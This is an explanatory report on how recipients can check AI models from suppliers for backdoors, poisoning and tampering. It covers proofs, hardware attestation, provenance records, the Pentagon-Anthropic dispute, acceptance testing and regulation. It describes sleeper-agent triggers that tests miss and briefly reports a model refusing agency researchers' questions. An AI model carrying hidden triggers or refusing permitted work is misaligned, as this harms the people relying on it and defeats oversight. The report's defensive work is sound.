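A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a calculation is correct without seeing the private data behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a particular model produced an output, proofs that every training step followed the rules, and proofs of a narrower property of the training. These proofs don't require a trusted auditor, but proving every step is extremely slow.

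*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves only that a model with hidden weights reaches a stated score on a chosen set of test inputs. This prevents the supplier from inventing the score, but the test is no better than any other acceptance test at revealing a rare trigger.

Secure hardware offers a faster alternative. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. When the program starts, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. This is called hardware attestation. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes efforts to use it to produce signed records of the software and data in a training run.

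Large training runs are still a problem. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported that secure GPU computing did not yet support work spread over several GPUs. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) had described newer chips with encrypted links between the GPUs in one system. That may be enough to serve a large model, but a frontier training run can use thousands of GPUs in many systems. For older equipment, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) suggests a compromise in which ordinary GPUs do most of the computation and a small secure processor rechecks random parts of it.

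Physical access is a more basic weakness. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), designers have traded resistance to physical attack for speed. That choice makes sense when a customer trusts the company that runs the data centre, but less so when the machines belong to a supplier the customer suspects. Srivastava and colleagues add that an attacker who extracts the signing key from even one GPU removes all the security guarantees.

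| Method | Largest model or task tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Memory tests on a training record (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters | About 1.3% of the original training computation, by calculation, plus any repeated segments |
| Exact retraining (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million parameters | 1.2 to 1.4 times normal training time for the trainer, 1.3 to 1.7 times for the auditor |
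| Signed record of every step (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion parameters | Up to 1.19 times the training time and 1.11 times the memory |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training, as cited by Srivastava and colleagues | 10 million parameters | 22 minutes for one step on 16 images |
| Running a finished model on secure GPUs (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*) | 70 billion parameters | Under 7% at 8 billion parameters, almost nothing at 70 billion |

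### Checking that the served model is the audited one

A customer with only black-box access faces a further problem, because the supplier can pass an audit with one model and serve another. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses secure hardware to connect the two. In outline, the check works like this:

1. The auditor's tests run inside a trusted execution environment, which hashes the model and signs the hash together with the results.
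2. The supplier later serves the model from another trusted environment. The software there hashes the weights as it loads them.
3. The customer sends a fresh random number, and the hardware returns a signed statement that includes this number, the hash of the software and the hash of the weights. The random number prevents the supplier from replaying an old statement.
4. The customer compares the hashes with those in the audit and sends its requests over an encrypted connection that ends inside the attested environment.

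Without the last step, the supplier could attest one machine and answer from another. The hashes should also cover the chat template, the adapters and the inference code, because the supplier could use any of these to change the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

The prototype ran on ordinary processors and was slow. *Attestable Audits* estimates that an audit on suitable GPUs could cost as little as five times as much as a normal run, which may be acceptable because each model version needs only one audit. The customer also has to trust the hardware vendor. Running the audit on several vendors' hardware reduces that dependence, but each extra system is another place the model or the tests could leak from.

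Zero-knowledge proofs could link each answer to a model without secure hardware. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offered this, and that it was still far too expensive for commercial use with frontier models. Without secure hardware or such proofs, a customer can send a fixed set of prompts from time to time and compare the answers with those recorded at the audit. This might reveal a switch to a different model but would probably miss a small edit.

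### Which records expose which faults

The table assumes that the recipient actually makes the check, and that whoever vouches for the record is honest, except in the last column.

| Record | Poisoned dataset | Insider's weight edit | Re-uploader's edit | Malicious template | Supplier's own backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's signature | No | Only if made after signing | Yes | Yes, if someone changed a signed template | No |
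| SLSA build record | No, but can identify the dataset | Yes, if made outside the official build | Yes | Yes, if added outside the official build | No |
| AI bill of materials | Helps to trace it once known | No | No | No | No |
| Lineage tool | No | No | No, but can identify the base model | No | No |
| Proof of training data | Only if the poison was undeclared, and not reliably | Yes, if large enough to detect or made after the final signed checkpoint | Yes, by comparison with the final checkpoint | No | Only if it required undeclared data or edits |
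| Attestation of the served model | No | Only if made after the audit | Only if made after the audit | Only if changed after the audit and included in the hash | No |

The records work best against changes made between two trusted points, such as an edit by someone who re-uploads a model. They help least against poisoned data and a supplier's own backdoor, because the fault is already present when the records begin. Even proof of which data a model was trained on may not help against a careful supplier, which could openly declare harmless-looking data that passes on a hidden preference, as Draganov and colleagues' data did.

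### A worked example

Suppose a contractor delivers a model to a government department as a single GGUF file. The contractor started with an open model, trained an adapter on records of the department's work, merged the adapter into the weights, compressed the result and wrote a chat template. It then signed the file. The table shows what the department could check at each step if the contractor also supplied the intermediate files.

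| Link | What the department can check | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Developer trains the open model | The developer's documentation | Whether the data or the weights contained a backdoor |
| Contractor downloads the model | Whether the copy matches the developer's signed hash | Nothing important, if the developer signed the release |
| Contractor trains the adapter | The training data, and whether a repeat run behaves similarly | Whether small differences are rounding or tampering |
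| Contractor merges the adapter | Whether the merged weights equal W + BA | Little |
| Contractor compresses the model | Whether the same program and settings give the same weights | Little |
| Contractor writes the template | Differences from the developer's official template | Whether a reader would recognise a malicious line |
| Contractor delivers the file | The contractor's signature | Little, if the department has the right key |

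If the department receives only the GGUF file, it can verify the contractor's signature and read the template. It can't use signatures to trace the file back to the developer, because fine-tuning, merging and compression all change the weights, so the file's hash can't match anything the developer signed. Cisco's tool would probably identify the base model if that model is in its database, since the tool recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized copy in Cisco's test. It wouldn't show whether the contractor had added a backdoor.

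With the intermediate files, the department can verify much of what happened between the original weights and the delivered file by repeating the merge and compression. Merging is simple arithmetic, and most compression programs produce the same weights when rerun with the same version, settings and sample data. The department should compare the weights rather than the file hashes, because a GGUF file also stores descriptive information that can change the hash even when the weights are identical.

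The adapter's training is harder to verify. The department could avoid the problem by doing the training itself with the contractor's data and code, then doing the merge and compression on its own machines. It would still have to check the data and code for poison, but nobody could have edited the weights between those steps.

The first link, the developer's original training of the model, would remain unverified because few developers of open models publish a training record that an outsider can check. If the developer had planted a backdoor, or had unknowingly introduced one by training on poisoned web pages, the department could reproduce every later step perfectly and still carry the backdoor into its own copy.

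## How customers and governments accept and run a received system

A recipient that has checked every available record still has to decide whether to use the system. In 2026 the US Department of Defense and Anthropic went to court after such a decision. The dispute began over a contract term, but much of it came to be about what a supplier can do to a model before and after delivery.

### The contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

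US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov. This version of Claude is for national security work and runs on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a largely undisputed account of what followed.

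Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated AI surveillance. The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. Thayer (2026) defends that view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a supplier which reserves such control creates "operational uncertainty" for the military.

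On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from all commercial dealings with the company.

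The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws and notified the company on 4 March. Anthropic (2026) says in its brief on the second designation that it did not receive the written determination until 19 March.

### What each side claimed and what supported it

Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract, also wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed the company's red lines. He warned of "hidden biases or backdoors" as well, but described no technical means of doing any of this.

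Anthropic told the appeals court that it has no "kill switch" for a deployed model and cannot see how the Pentagon uses it, according to Axios' *Anthropic*. Two of its executives said in California that Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or its main contractor, and that the weights then stay fixed. They said the company cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a monitor that assigns risk scores to prompts, but by their account Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. To change anything, Anthropic has to supply a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

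The government offered no evidence against this account, and its argument changed. On 17 March Michael still thought Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers later called the threat "model poisoning" and told the court that access to a deployed model was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

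| Claim | Made by | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation | Michael | No technical means described; the government later dropped the claim |
| Anthropic has no access after deployment | Anthropic | Declarations by its executives, which the government did not rebut |
| Anthropic could poison a future version | The government | Anthropic controls the training; no evidence that it had done this or planned to |
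| Pentagon testing would reveal such a change | Anthropic | A description of the tests, which the government did not rebut; no measured detection rate |
| Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations | Michael | His account of a meeting about exceptions to the two restrictions |

### The court rulings

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and that the company did not fit the first law, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system or maliciously add an unwanted function. The government's own conduct counted against it, because Michael had written to Amodei the day after the designation that they were "very close" to a deal, and officials later discussed working with Anthropic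 on its Mythos model. This is good evidence that officials did not regard Anthropic as a saboteur, but it has no bearing on whether a supplier could plant a fault.

In the second case, in Washington, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit went the other way and refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the court's reasoning, which weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against courts managing military AI during a war. In April the court asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", and Judge Karen LeCraft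 Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add a function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not require malicious intent, though Henderson, who dissented, would have. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority thought the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access afterwards.

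The majority relied partly on two incidents that look less serious in the California record. In the first, Claude refused questions from researchers at a government agency. The California record describes a similar incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve it. In the second, Anthropic allegedly objected to a military operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

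Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises the ruling for treating the ability to manipulate a product as enough to make its supplier a supply chain risk. The firm asks whether this would cover a cloud provider that threatened to cut off a government for not paying its bills.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse thought the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Lin's injunction blocks the first designation, but the second remains in force (National Law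 Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). The Pentagon can therefore still order contractors to remove Anthropic's products from defence work.

### What fixed weights do not rule out

Neither court found that Anthropic had planted a backdoor. The courts disagreed mainly about whether the law requires malice, and they did not settle the technical question.

Anthropic's evidence is a good answer to the claim that it could control a deployed model remotely, which network records and a description of the hosting can settle. It doesn't address the claim about poisoned updates, because a sleeper agent's weights are also fixed, and its trigger could appear in the middle of an operation without anyone contacting the model. Michael's memo combined the two threats, but assessing poisoned updates requires evidence about how the supplier made the model.

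The Pentagon tests each Claude model with prompts that imitate real tasks and compares its answers with those of people and other models. These tests should find refusals like those at the CDC, which came up in ordinary work, but they would probably miss a backdoor that only a rare input triggers. Lin noted that the government had produced no evidence that the tests were inadequate. That was reasonable given the evidence before her, but it does not show how often such tests find a backdoor.

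The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If the Pentagon changed suppliers, it would therefore have to trust a different company, but the new model would be about as hard to check.

### What a supplier can still change

The risk after delivery depends on who runs the model and who installs updates. The table describes typical arrangements, which a contract can make stricter or looser.

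| Arrangement | What the supplier can change after acceptance | What the recipient can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Weights, hidden instructions, filters and tools, possibly without notice | Its own prompts and the answers; hardware attestation if the supplier offers it |
| Customer-controlled cloud | The versions on offer, and when old ones disappear; the cloud provider controls the machines | Prompts, answers, permissions and network logs; often not the weights |
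| Isolated network | Nothing until someone carries in an update | All traffic and activity on the network; the weights only if the contract allows it |
| Open weights on the recipient's machines | Nothing in the copy already downloaded | Weights, activations, template and code; rarely the training data |

An isolated network protects well against a supplier that wants to interfere later, and makes stolen data harder to send out. But the model still reads documents, messages and dates from outside, and any of these could contain a trigger. Isolation also does nothing to stop a payload that gives bad advice to the people on the network.

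Open weights allow the most thorough inspection, but the recipient has to do the security work that the supplier would otherwise do. A small organisation might be safer with a hosted model from a supplier it has good reason to trust than with downloaded weights that nobody on its staff can examine.

In a customer-controlled cloud, only the supplier and the cloud company may be able to open the model, even though the customer owns the account, the storage and the encryption keys. The contract should state who can read the weights, who can replace them and whether the customer can refuse a new version.

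### An acceptance procedure

No acceptance procedure can show that a system has no hidden fault. It can exclude many common ones, and it gives the recipient a known starting point for investigating anything that goes wrong later. A reasonable procedure has seven steps:

1. **Make an inventory.** List the weights, tokenizer, template, adapters, inference code, tools, memory and update channel. Record the version of each, who supplied it and who can change it.
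2. **Verify the files.** Check signatures against keys obtained separately, and refuse any file that the signed list omits. Store the hashes of everything accepted.
3. **Scan the files.** Look for malware, read the template and any skills, and compare the weights with the base model if a trusted copy exists. Use a trigger scanner where the files allow it.
4. **Test the system on the recipient's own cases.** Run the final version, after any adaptation and compression, with the tools it will have in use.
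5. **Start with limited use.** Give the system low-stakes work for a few weeks and keep full logs.
6. **Repeat the checks after every update.** Apply them to new templates, plugins and inference software as well as new weights.
7. **Keep the earlier version.** Store it where neither the supplier nor the system itself can alter it, and practise switching back.

The fourth step needs the most thought, because the recipient knows things about its own work that no public benchmark covers. Testers should use the organisation's own name, locations, file paths and main suppliers. They should also set the clock forward, vary conversation length and put fake passwords where the agent can find them. These conditions activated several of the experimental backdoors described earlier. Testing them takes little effort, but it will miss a backdoor whose trigger nobody thinks of.

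Running the same cases on the old and new versions makes an update easier to judge. If the old version fails 2% of cases and the new one 4%, a tester needs about 1,100 cases for each version to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference. A small organisation could collect these cases from past work that has known good answers. The cases should stay private, because a supplier that had them could tune a model to pass them.

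Each update is another chance for a fault to enter. If r is the chance that an update brings in a serious fault which the checks miss, the chance that at least one of k updates does so is

1 − (1 − r)^k.

If r is 0.5%, the yearly risk is about 5.8% with twelve updates a year and about 1% with two. These values of r are illustrative, since nobody has measured it. But delaying updates leaves known weaknesses in place for longer, so a recipient might install urgent security fixes quickly and accept new model versions less often.

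Returning to the earlier version does not always remove the fault. The two versions may share a poisoned base model, and the newer one may have written to the agent's memory before anyone noticed the fault. The recipient therefore also needs a copy of the memory from before the update. Customers of a hosted service can rarely store an old version, but they can ask the provider to keep them on one version, notify them of changes and offer the old and new versions side by side for a period.

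### Systems inherited through a merger or a change of contractor

An organisation that inherits a working system cannot run an ordinary acceptance test before use, because people already depend on the system. Its first job is to stop unplanned changes while it learns what it has received. It should suspend automatic updates, except urgent security fixes, and save a complete copy of the system and its logs. It should then replace every password and key, because the former contractor and its subcontractors may still have remote access.

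The next task is to interview the people who built and ran the system before they leave. The most useful questions are about exceptions, such as why the agent never contacts a certain customer or always sends one kind of file to a particular address. An unexplained rule might be a harmless fix for a forgotten problem, or it might be malicious. Deleting it without a test could bring back the old problem, so the new owner should run a copy of the system with and without the rule and compare the results.

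The new owner also needs to check the agent's memory, and can do so by running the same tasks with the inherited memory and with an empty one, then examining the records that cause any differences. This test will miss a record that only a rare task retrieves, so where the stakes are high, it is safer to rebuild the memory from documents of known origin, even though the agent will be less useful at first.

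The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) asks organisations that transfer a model or training data to involve those responsible for the data and to dispose of the assets securely, so that security problems do not pass from one system to another. But a buyer needs the training records to investigate a fault. The sale contract can require the seller to hand over the records before deleting its own copies.

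The Pentagon's attempt to remove Claude shows how far a system can spread. In March its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days. The California court noted that contractors also supplied products that included Claude or that they had built with its help. Uninstalling a model does not remove the code it wrote, the documents it edited or any model trained on its answers. An organisation that replaces a system because it suspects sabotage has to trace these too, while one that is only changing suppliers can usually leave them in place.

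### Limiting the damage from an undetected fault

Some faults will pass every check, so the recipient should limit the harm a triggered system could do, usually by restricting what the system can reach. These restrictions work even if the recipient doesn't know the trigger, so they complement detection.

| Control | What it prevents or limits | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Access to data, money and systems that the task does not need | Misuse of the access that the task does need |
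| Isolated execution | Damage to other systems from code that the agent runs | Faults in the work that people take out and use |
| Restricted network traffic | Leaks to unapproved addresses, and downloads from them | Leaks through approved channels, such as email |
| Human approval of consequential actions | Large or irreversible actions that look wrong | Actions that look reasonable, and many small ones |

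**Limited permissions.** An agent that summarises invoices needs permission to read them but not to pay them. An agent that must make payments should have a limit on the total as well as on each payment. With only a $1,000 limit per payment, a triggered agent could make 500 payments of $900 and lose $450,000. Permissions should expire when the task ends. The agent should never have write access to the backups the organisation would need after an incident.

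**Isolated execution.** A sandbox confines the programs an agent runs, provided that the organisation keeps valuable credentials out of it. The logs should go to a separate machine so that an agent whose hidden behaviour has been triggered cannot erase them.

Rules that restrict a system's network traffic have to cover every route out, including the name lookups that JFrog's backdoored model used to leak secrets. An agent that can email customers could still hide a secret in an ordinary-looking message.

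**Human approval** works best when the system rarely asks for it. A reviewer who spends one minute on each of 300 daily requests has five hours of work and will soon stop reading closely. Approval should therefore cover actions that are damaging or hard to undo, such as deleting records, changing permissions or publishing software. The reviewer should see the action as it appears in the tool call, because a triggered agent could write a misleading summary.

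These controls do much less against a payload made only of words. A model needs no special permission to recommend a particular supplier, leave a risk out of a briefing or encourage a user to do something dangerous. The person who follows the advice carries out the payload with their own authority. The same applies to a model with a secret loyalty, and to one that writes subtly insecure code if reviewers miss the flaw.

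Biased advice is also slow to detect from results. Suppose a model should recommend each of two equally good suppliers half the time but recommends one of them 55% of the time. An auditor would need about 780 recommendations to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias. A department that received 100 a year would wait nearly eight years. It could get an answer sooner by giving the model invented bids and swapping only the suppliers' names, although this fails if the model recognises the test. For important decisions, a person can also record their own judgment before reading the model's advice, or consult a model from an unrelated developer.

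Permissions and firewalls cannot prevent a model from refusing to work. The Pentagon worried that Claude might stop cooperating during an operation. Operators can prepare for a refusal by practising with an alternative, such as a second supplier's model or a manual procedure. The alternative should not depend on the same base model, because a shared fault could disable both.

### What governments require

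Governments have begun to regulate AI supply chains, but none of the measures described here requires a recipient to search a model for backdoors before accepting it. Most deal with the supplier's identity, its security practices or the records it keeps.

The two US laws in the Anthropic dispute let officials exclude a supplier they consider a risk without first finding a fault in its product. The Pentagon's earlier approvals of Anthropic included a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, and a high-level federal cloud-services authorisation for Claude. Those processes examine an organisation and its computer security, and were not designed to find hidden behaviour in a model's weights.

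The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to adopt an AI security policy that covers model tampering and supply chain attacks and includes standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. It also calls for a security framework for AI contractors that covers data poisoning. The Pentagon could use these powers to demand searches for backdoors, but the Act does not specifically require them. A separate provision excludes DeepSeek's AI from Pentagon systems because of its origin, regardless of test results.

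In April 2025, the White House budget office issued two AI memos for civilian agencies. One requires agencies to test AI before using it in high-impact decisions. An agency that cannot see the model or its data may test the system by sending queries and observing the answers. This is practical, but proofs about black-box testing show that it cannot rule out a well-made backdoor. The other memo, on buying AI, encourages agencies to require suppliers to notify them before adding new AI features.

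An executive order of July 2025 addresses one possible payload, partisan bias. It requires language models bought by federal agencies to avoid deliberately built-in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Guidance on the order relies largely on supplier documents and user complaints, neither of which is likely to reveal a bias that the supplier is hiding. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, from the same month, is the most explicit about backdoors. It directs a government testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to assess AI from rival countries for "backdoors and other malicious behavior", but this does not oblige buyers to test the systems they receive.

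National cyber agencies have mostly issued advice. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends tracking where data came from, signing trusted versions and checking for poisoned data. NCSC-NZ's later joint guidance raises the same concern about the other parts of a delivered system. The British code of practice has the most direct advice on acceptance. It advises organisations to rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use, and developers to publish hashes of model components and treat a major update as a new version that needs fresh security tests. A recipient who follows all of this advice could still miss a rare trigger.

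California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors and how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes. Such protection helps guard against an insider who edits a checkpoint. But SB 53 does not itself require an outside audit, and the disclosures cover a developer's general practice, so customers learn little from them about the copy they receive.

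The European Union's AI Act comes closest to creating a legal duty to look for hidden sabotage. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. These duties do not apply yet, and the Act does not require a particular scan or a minimum detection rate.

Where the law has no such requirement, a large customer can use its contract to require access to the weights for its own auditors, the intermediate files from each stage of production, and advance notice of every change. If the supplier offers a clean scan as evidence, the customer should ask which kinds of backdoor the scanner has caught in tests, how many it missed, and how many clean models it wrongly flagged.
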